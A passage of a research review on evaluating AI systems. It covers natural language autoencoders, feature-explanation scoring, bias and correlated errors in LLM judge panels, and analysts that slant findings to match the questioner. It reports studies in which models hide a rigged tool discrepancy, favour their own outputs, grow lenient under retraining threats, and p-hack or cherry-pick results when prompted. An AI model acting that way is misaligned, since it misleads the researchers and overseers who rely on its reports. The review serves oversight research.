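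The replication is limited because it used a small, old model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. NLAs for larger models may therefore be more truthful, but if so, one cannot tell from the FVE.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, also graded the claims, and such graders can miss things. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, planted the same odd word in every description of one kind and in none of the other. A model asked to tell the two kinds apart did not notice it. But overlooking a meaningless word differs from misjudging a factual claim, and the grader's errors would have to differ greatly between the two NLAs to create an elevenfold gap. DeepSeek also rated only 7.4% of the claims from Anthropic's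 released Qwen NLA as supported, close to the replication's 7.6%.

Changing the reward can reduce unsupported claims. The usual reward depends on a single best guess at the activation. If a description narrows four equally likely directions down to two opposite ones, the average of those two is zero, so the best guess doesn't improve and the useful information isn't rewarded. Lek and colleagues instead added noise to the activation and rewarded descriptions that helped the reconstructor remove it, so descriptions were rewarded for ruling out possibilities. On three models, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from between 78% and 84% to between 61% and 73%, and the descriptions stayed about as useful. Like the usual reward, the new one doesn't check whether the text is true.

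### Claims that barely affect the score

An activation contains a lot of information, so one false claim in a description may hardly change the reconstruction, even if it is the claim that an auditor cares about. Denamganaï edited descriptions so that one claim contradicted the conversation, then tested whether the original description led to a more accurate reconstruction than the edited version. It did in 60.2% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. There were only 35 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 73%.

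The test favoured the NLA because the descriptions were scored using its own reconstructor, and the result could be compared with the real activation, which no human reader can do. But the test may also have been too hard, because Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true. If the original claim was itself a confabulation, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to score better.

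Sood looked at claims about causes, using two of the smaller released NLAs. A model answered questions twice, once plainly and once under some influence, such as a user's stated opinion. A simple classifier that used only the words in the NLA's descriptions predicted almost perfectly which answer the model had chosen, and fairly well which way the influence had pushed. On survey questions, its predictions of whether the influence had changed the answer scored only 0.58 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. In one of these datasets, a classifier that used the activations scored 0.77, against 0.58 for the descriptions, so the activations contained information that the NLA had left out.

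To find out why, Sood added a sentence to each of 200 descriptions, saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model's answer or that it had not. The true sentence did not improve the reconstruction any more than the false one. Rewarding an NLA for reconstruction therefore does not train it to report the cause of an answer, or to get the cause right if it reports one.

### When careful explanations score worst

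Feature explanations can also score low even when people have good reason to prefer them. Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reading 50 explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

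They then built an agent that, besides reading snippets, could write new sentences to test a hypothesis, look for counterexamples, and strengthen a feature to see what the model wrote. They also asked interpretability experts to explain features using similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the explanations of 27 features.

| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
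| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

The experts' explanations scored lowest by a wide margin, not far above guessing. One feature was active on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date". An expert's explanation that spelled this out scored 59% on detection. Delphi wrote only "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%. For another feature, an expert's explanation that it predicts a next word related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

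Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalised the experts for being thorough. A feature's strongest activations often look tidy, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much messier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which the scorer handled poorly. They also see weak evidence that many features have no neat one-sentence explanation, in which case no method could score much higher.

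I'm not convinced that the human explanations were better. The people who judged them better had also chosen the criteria, and the experts wrote to meet those criteria rather than to help a small model sort passages. With 27 features, a few awkward ones could also affect the result a lot. A stronger scorer or a human might be able to use the qualifications, and testing the same explanations with several scorers would be an easy way to find out.

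The study shows that detection and fuzzing measure how well one particular reader can use an explanation to sort one particular set of examples. Optimising for the score also changes how explainers behave. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its explanations drifted towards Delphi's style. The agent rarely strengthened features to see their effects, since doing so did not raise the score. For one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several styles and kept the highest-scoring one scored higher than both Delphi and the agent.

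### The case for using explanations as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an NLA's descriptions only as leads to check by other means, and don't ask anyone to believe its individual claims. On this view, a high rate of false details is a nuisance but doesn't refute the method, as long as the conclusions rest on other evidence.

In one of their investigations, for example, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph showed features for a number ending in 91 before the tool had returned anything, and these contributed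 more to the model's answer than the tool's result did.

Null comparisons also give the NLAs some support. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* reports that an activation's own description led to much better reconstructions than a description of noise or of a different text, across layers 10 to 25 of the model. The descriptions therefore carry information specific to each text.

The reply is a good one for researchers who run the second test. It is weaker when that test is laborious or impossible, which is when people most want to trust the description. Šekrst and Geld point out that careful causal experiments take a lot of human effort for each prompt, and that newer methods are attractive because they avoid this work. They also worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts might treat a description as testimony, or conclude that a model is innocent because no description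 mentions wrongdoing.

The value of a source of leads also depends on how many turn out to be wrong and how many could have been found without it, for instance by a model that reads only the transcript. The best evidence on this is the audit of the model with a hidden motive, which compared success rates with and without an NLA, but it covered only one model.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty about features by reporting every score next to the score for a randomised copy of the model, and by using counterexamples that are hard to tell from real cases. A large gap between the two scores would show that training matters to the result. Researchers would still need to intervene on the feature to show that it does what the explanation says, because a wrong explanation would predict an effect that doesn't appear. Šekrst and Geld give the example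 of Claude Haiku 3.5 naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers should run a version of the test with invented people on NLAs. They could train an NLA on a model, then teach invented facts to the model but not to the NLA. If the descriptions reported those facts more often than a reader of the text could guess them, the information must have come from the activations. This should be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found informally that an NLA trained on one version of a model works well on other versions. If the descriptions filled in stereotypes instead, as the older methods did, the descriptions' claims about a model's hidden knowledge would lose most of their credibility.

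Anthropic's rhyme and reward experiments were individual demonstrations, but researchers could also use this kind of editing as a measurement. They could draw claims at random from many descriptions, write down how editing each claim should change the model's behaviour if the claim is true, edit that claim alone, and count how often the prediction holds. Edits to claims known to be false would be the control. Lek and colleagues cite a related test called CHIVE, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt, compared with reading the original text alone.

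Claims about a model's beliefs would remain the hardest to settle. As prompts became more realistic, the NLA tended to report less often that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, but Šekrst and Geld note that this would also happen if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests, and tests that look entirely natural but that the model can recognise for some other reason.

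## Do several judges cancel one another's errors?

Taking a majority vote among several judges removes errors that they make on different transcripts, but keeps those that most of them share. Whether a panel helps therefore depends on what causes the errors. The most studied causes are the order in which a judge reads the answers, the length of the answers, a bias toward text like the judge's own, and a tendency to approve.

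### Order and length

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. To test for this, researchers show it the same pair in both orders and count how often its verdict changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test on judges from four families (each a developer's series of related models) of open models released in 2024. The verdict changed for 55.4% of pairs, and the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Random wavering can't explain so many changes. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

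More recent judges differ a lot in how the order of the options affects them. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of pairs of summaries and looked at the cases where this affected the verdict. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such cases, choosing the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908, choosing the second both times in 794 and the first both times in one.

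Even capable models can be swayed by the order in which options appear. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning study's original design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the original in one order but the flawed version when the order was reversed. In 92.0% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw, according to another Claude model that graded the explanations.

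Order can matter even when a judge scores answers against written criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order within the scoring instructions altered the top choice of the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in 21% to 38% of cases. Averaging over both orders removes a consistent bias, but when a judge reverses its verdict, the average is a tie, which hides any real preference it had.

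Length is harder to study because longer answers are often more complete. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that advantage may be deserved. A fairer test would break the link between length and quality, for example by padding an answer without adding information. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment of this type, in which researchers paired long answers with unrelated questions and some judges still scored them well. Those judges were probably using length as a shortcut for assessing completeness.

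### A preference for familiar answers

Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. The judges did not know which model had written each answer. On average, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large. Revealing the models' names made the effect slightly smaller.

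This method compares judges on identical answers, so a model gets no credit for writing well. But it treats the other judges' opinion as the standard, and the comparison with doctors' rankings was still incomplete. An erratic judge can also look biased, because ranking at random would place its own weak answers near the middle on average, higher than competent judges would. That could explain the small effects for the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came near the bottom. It can't explain why Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, when the other judges placed them about second on average.

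*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests earlier claims of self-preference against a null comparison. Those claims relied on cases in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer. Because the judge had already failed these questions, it may have been unable to tell which answer was better. The null comparison replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, so that self-preference could not explain the judge's choice.

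On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9% of being better, and other models' wrong answers 37.6%, so it showed no self-preference. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, so some of its preference was real. Across all the experiments, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the judges were from 2024, and the share may differ for current models.

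The remaining preference probably has more to do with how familiar the text is than with who wrote it. The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested never saw their own text, but they supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Those answers were also more predictable to them, with each token getting about twice the probability on average. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, but this is an association and doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

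*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. In the study, models judged selections made by themselves or by other models. Selections carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. When the selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author's identity is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove the familiar writing style.

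### Readiness to approve

In *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback.

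As with rare refusals, ordinary accuracy does not reveal this fault. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

It is less clear why the judges accept so much invalid feedback. To reject a comment, a judge has to work out what the program does, what the student intended and why the suggested repair would fail. It may approve by default when it finds no fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Later models can be too strict instead, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when Im gave it the company policy to apply.

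### When a bias becomes a spurious finding

A model that approves too readily is especially dangerous when it checks another model's findings. If the rates for student feedback applied here, it would pass at least three quarters of the invented patterns it was supposed to catch. When a judge with the same fault grades agents' work, it passes work that failed, and researchers miss the failures they were looking for.

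Order effects mostly add noise to rankings. They average out if researchers randomise the order, but create a false difference if one model's answers always come first. Length bias does not average out. A model comparing two others might report that the wordier one is more careful, and a judge with the same bias would confirm the claim on new answers. Self-preference mainly distorts rankings that include the judge or related models. It matters less when a judge is counting refusals, though a judge could still miss a related model's mistake because the judge would make the same one.

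### The case for a panel

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every judge is right more often than not, and they err independently, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% of the time with nine.

A panel also reduces the effect of errors that only one judge makes. GPT-5.6 Sol lifts its own answers by 2.94 places, but this moves the average of eight judges by only 0.37 places. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets.

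The panel's membership still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing it altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each model family equal weight. Condorcet's result also assumes that judges err independently, which language models may not do, because they learn from overlapping text and their developers train them in similar ways.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

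*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models also made similar errors when they had different developers and designs.

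Random picking is too low a baseline for how often two models share an error, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared error if both models were right. Neither possibility makes a vote safer, since a panel that falls for a tempting answer is as wrong as one whose members copied each other.

Shared errors also affect scores when a model judges without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. They underestimated stronger models, because they gave no credit for correct answers that they would have gotten wrong.

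Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of this similarity called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. For one question, it is the chance that both would choose the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. The measure averages this over all questions. The agreement expected from two independent models is

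*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options per question, assuming every question has the same number. The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models assign probability 1 to each answer they choose, and both get the same 80% of four-option questions right and the other 20% wrong. Then *c*ₑ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option (*c*ₒ = 1) and 0.42 if they always choose different wrong options (*c*ₒ = 0.8). An older measure, error consistency, is 1 in both cases because it uses only whether each answer was right.

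Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, although the smaller model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers as correct, and that model had scored 51%. A judge may therefore favour some models even when it is not one of those being compared.

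### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A simple formula describes how shared errors affect a panel. Each judge's result on a transcript is 1 if the judge makes an error and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that all results have the same variance, σ², and that any two judges' results have the same correlation, ρ.

1. Each of the *k* judges adds σ² to the variance of their total, and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². The total therefore has variance *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ².
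2. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average, σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.
3. The average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*.
4. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For nine judges with an error correlation of 0.4, *m* is 9/(1 + 3.2), or about 2.1. Adding more judges hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

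Counting judges' votes as if they were independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared two significance tests on the same votes from ten small open judges. One test treated each vote as a separate observation, and the other treated each pair of answers as one observation. On the worst-affected part of the benchmark, 28% of samples were significant only in the test that counted votes. The sample size reported for a panel should therefore be the number of transcripts, however many judges read each one.

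The formula describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs where judges with a strong order bias had favoured the answer originally labelled correct, so that those judges were now wrong. The effective number, calculated from the judges' votes, rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority became less accurate. The average correlation can therefore be low even when a group of judges fail together.

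### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The label that most of 100 human readers had chosen counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations.

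To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, allowing for how much people disagreed about each item.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges | Shortfall | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points | 2.35 |
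| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points | 2.48 |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI it did much worse. But choosing the best member requires labelled data, and Kohli identified it with the same labels that measured its accuracy. Someone without labels might have picked one of the weaker judges, so a vote still gives some protection against relying on a weak judge.

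Many of the items were also ambiguous. If 45 readers choose one label and 40 choose another, models that all choose the second have not made much of a mistake. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the effective number rose to just 2.67 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number slightly, from 2.18 to 1.94.

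Using different companies' models did little to help. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

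Small open models made different mistakes from large commercial ones. On the first set, adding five of them to six commercial judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-judge panel above still did better, at 93.3%. On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough.

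### Voting rules that allow for shared errors

A majority vote gives two near-identical judges twice the influence of one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model that physicists developed for interacting magnets. If *J* is 1 when a judge says yes and 0 when it says no, the best rule is to answer yes when

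*b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ ≥ 0

The *a* terms weight individual judges, as in an ordinary weighted vote. The *b*ⱼₖ terms adjust the total when judges *j* and *k* both say yes. If the judges' tendency to agree doesn't depend on the true answer, the *b* terms are zero, but the individual weights still have to account for the overlap between judges.

In an extreme theoretical case, every judge says yes half the time, whatever the truth. The judges tend to vote the same way, whether yes or no, when the true answer is yes, and to split when it is no. A single vote therefore carries no information about the answer, but the amount of agreement indicates it. On three real datasets, covering relevance, toxicity and summaries, the method improved on classical voting rules.

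The standard rules that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct labels to set the weights. A rule based on correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Hossain and colleagues screened 11 factuality and coding settings for two filters that allow for shared errors, and no setting met all their conditions for a useful filter. *CARE* (2026), which treats influences such as length as hidden common causes, warns that biases can compound when researchers combine judges. Kohli credits *CARE*'s method with reducing errors by up to 25%.

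Knowing which way judges tend to err helps more than a general correction. Because their judges approved too readily, Jain and colleagues rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 objected. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. For judges that report a pattern too readily, a sensible rule would be to accept the pattern only if nearly all of them report it. Setting either threshold requires human labels. With such labels, it may also be better to keep the weaker judges, since *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that the whole panel can give better-calibrated probabilities than its most accurate members alone.

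If one judge breaks down, for instance by refusing to score, a robust rule for combining the votes can limit the damage. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit. But no rule that uses only the votes can detect a mistake that every judge makes, because the votes would look the same if every judge were right.

### Disagreement as a guide to unclear cases

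Panels are more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges labelled the same 300 conversations, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 22%. Most disagreements were about borderline conversations, which a researcher can use to improve the judge's definitions.

In Kohli's MNLI results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If people had settled all the disputed items correctly, accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 97%. They would have had to read two thirds of the data, though clearer questions should produce fewer disputes.

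The remaining errors were 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label. If the judges had been independent, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the cases on which the panel agrees, particularly when the judges all tend to approve.

### What would settle how far diversity helps

The main studies of shared errors used exam questions, pairs of sentences and short answers. An agent's transcript gives judges more chances to miss different things, but also to miss the same thing. A direct test would use transcripts with planted behaviours and matched transcripts without them, so that the correct labels don't depend on human opinion. The most informative figure would be how often several judges report the same behaviour when it is absent.

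To make the comparison fair, researchers should also choose the best single judge on one set of transcripts and test it against the panel on another, with the same budget for each. They should vary the judges' family, size and training separately. The judges in Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel differed in both size and accuracy, so the results can't show which difference made their errors less alike.

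Giving judges different evidence may help more than changing the model. One judge could read the transcript, another could see only the changes the agent made, and a program could check the final state of the database. On Im's airline and retail conversations, a simple rule that checked the database agreed with people more often than any of the language models did. If such a panel made errors that were much less correlated than those of several models reading the same text, and was also more accurate, researchers would know that varying the evidence helps more than varying the model.

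## Do model analysts find what the questioner expects?

A researcher who suspects that model B gives up sooner than model A can ask an analyst "Does model B give up sooner?", "Does model A give up sooner?" or "How do the two models differ?" The transcripts are the same in each case, so the answers should agree.

The question can distort the answer in three ways. Its wording may push a judge towards one label in doubtful cases. The analyst may choose the evidence or method that best fits the hypothesis. Or it may count everything correctly and then write a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Checking the quotations and arithmetic won't reveal a biased selection of evidence or a slanted conclusion.

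Researchers often call all of this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found that the term has no consistent definition and covers behaviour from accepting a user's false claim to withholding criticism. Distortion can also arise without any attempt to please the user, when a model reasons from a false assumption in the question. *FramingQA* (2026) separates this from social pressure. For example, a request to describe the differences between two identical models assumes that they differ.

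### Opposite wordings of the same question

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same text, such as whether a response was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to exactly one. The questions covered whether an answer was true, whether a comment was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal.

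All 14 judges gave contradictory answers about some texts. The average rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5 and 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, which was the highest. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity questions, compared with 5.7% for the smaller 7B version. Rates also varied by task. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the toxicity questions and 10.7% of those about prohibited help.

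When the Llama models contradicted themselves, they tended to answer yes to both questions, while OpenAI's models tended to answer no to both. Because the contradictions lean one way, even a low rate of contradiction can distort the count of a rare behaviour. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 transcripts and consistently finds deception in 20. It contradicts itself on another 60, answering no to both questions in 50 of them and yes to both in 10. The judge then reports 30 deceptive transcripts if asked "Did the agent deceive the user?" and 70 if asked "Was the agent honest with the user?"

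Hwang and colleagues used single texts, so the rates could be quite different for transcripts with hundreds of messages. Some of the contradictions may also come from difficulty with negation, or from random variation in answers about borderline texts. Asking each question twice in the same words would help estimate how many contradictions come from random variation.

Information other than the text being judged can also shift a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges chose between two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin. Swapping the labels changed how often they picked the first answer by 18 percentage points. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so someone reading only those would have missed the bias. *Context Over Content* kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence about what would happen to the model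 that wrote them. Over 18,240 judgements, three judges were more lenient when that sentence warned that low scores would have consequences such as retraining. Telling a judge the purpose of an audit could therefore change the audit's result.

### Asking an analyst to "determine" or to "show"

The main experiments in which a model analyst's prompt reveals the result the user wants have used tables of data rather than transcripts. They are still relevant because analysing transcripts also involves many choices before reaching a conclusion. The analyst chooses what to read, count and quote, much as it chooses variables and statistical methods for a table.

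Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three of six departments and no rise in the other three. A sound analysis that pooled all departments and the whole period after the merger would find an average rise of about 2%. Fourteen models received the same data with one of three requests: to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to "show" that they do, or to "show" that they did not.

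The leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave estimates much closer to zero when asked to show no rise, and usually gave higher estimates when asked to show a rise. In general, the models that were most accurate with the neutral request changed their estimates most when asked to show no rise. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model able to identify several valid ways to analyse the data and interpret the context of a request is also better at detecting which answer the questioner wants. The pattern held when they relabelled the hospitals as shops.

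A user who asks a model to "show" something may want the best case for it, which a helpful assistant would supply. Allen and Peterson reply that the model could present the case charitably without changing its estimate. That is a fair standard when the true effect is known, but their measure doesn't isolate the estimate. They recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model that calculated a 2% rise, found it statistically insignificant and reported no effect was counted as having moved from 2% to 0%. Part of the shift may therefore reflect how the model worded its conclusion.

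The link between accuracy and susceptibility also warrants some caution, because a model whose neutral estimate is already far from the truth has no accurate finding to lose.

### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent carried out the whole study 20 times per prompt, from the plan to the written conclusion. The researchers recorded estimates and verdicts separately.

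With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When another prompt told it to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reported support in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had barely changed. The average share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which was within the margin of error. Codex reported support in 3 runs with the neutral prompt and in only 5 with the other prompt.

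Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code to missing decision rules. Its plans often included a rule, such as accepting the hypothesis if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 plans had a rule and 10 conclusions quoted one. Under the prompt to select supportive results, 8 plans had a rule and 2 conclusions quoted one. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under that prompt reported support, compared with 2 of the 9 under the neutral prompt. Only three runs loosened their criteria.

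Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Only three more plans lacked a rule than under the neutral prompt, but 16 more runs reported support. At least six of the eight runs with a rule in their plan still reported support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. A rule in the plan evidently gave little protection when the agent decided for itself whether to apply it.

This prompt was an instruction to cherry-pick, so the result mostly shows that Claude Code followed it. A milder prompt described the agents as social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but average estimates hardly changed. An increase from 2 to 5 could easily be chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

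### When the search for support looks legitimate

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested the same two products in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They ran 640 sessions on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Each of their eight prompts paired one of two descriptions of the research with one of four levels of pressure.

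According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant findings and called them misconduct. But when a prompt described searching for such findings as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many specifications (choices of variables, sample and statistical model) and reported inflated effects. The inflation was greater in studies whose design left more room for choice.

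Refusals therefore seem to depend on whether the request looks like misconduct. A Japanese experiment also suggests this. In *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, Kawahara and Iwase (2026) asked chatbots to remove outliers after the fact to make a result significant. Claude consistently refused, while ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three helped at least 75% of the time when asked to stop data collection at a convenient point, which is less obviously wrong.

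*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which varied both the model and the attitude it was told to take. Four models ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, one of which concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The most sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as probably false. The most extreme prompt in its favour told the analyst to maximise the evidence for it without disclosing this in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the extreme prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

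Bertran and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full transcript of every run and reject those with serious faults. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two prompts that asked for supporting evidence, and 21% to 23% under the others. Removing those runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. An analysis can use an acceptable method and still mislead if the analyst chose that method for its result.

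### Correct findings in a slanted report

Balani and Panda tested only the last stage, in which a model explains results someone else has already calculated. They gave a model one of four statistical summaries with one of four instructions, and collected 30 responses to each combination. A judge given the correct interpretation marked whether each response got the substance wrong. The table leaves out the instruction to be completely honest, under which errors occurred only with the small sample (13%).

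| What the data showed | Neutral instruction | Instruction to look for support | Instruction to look for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
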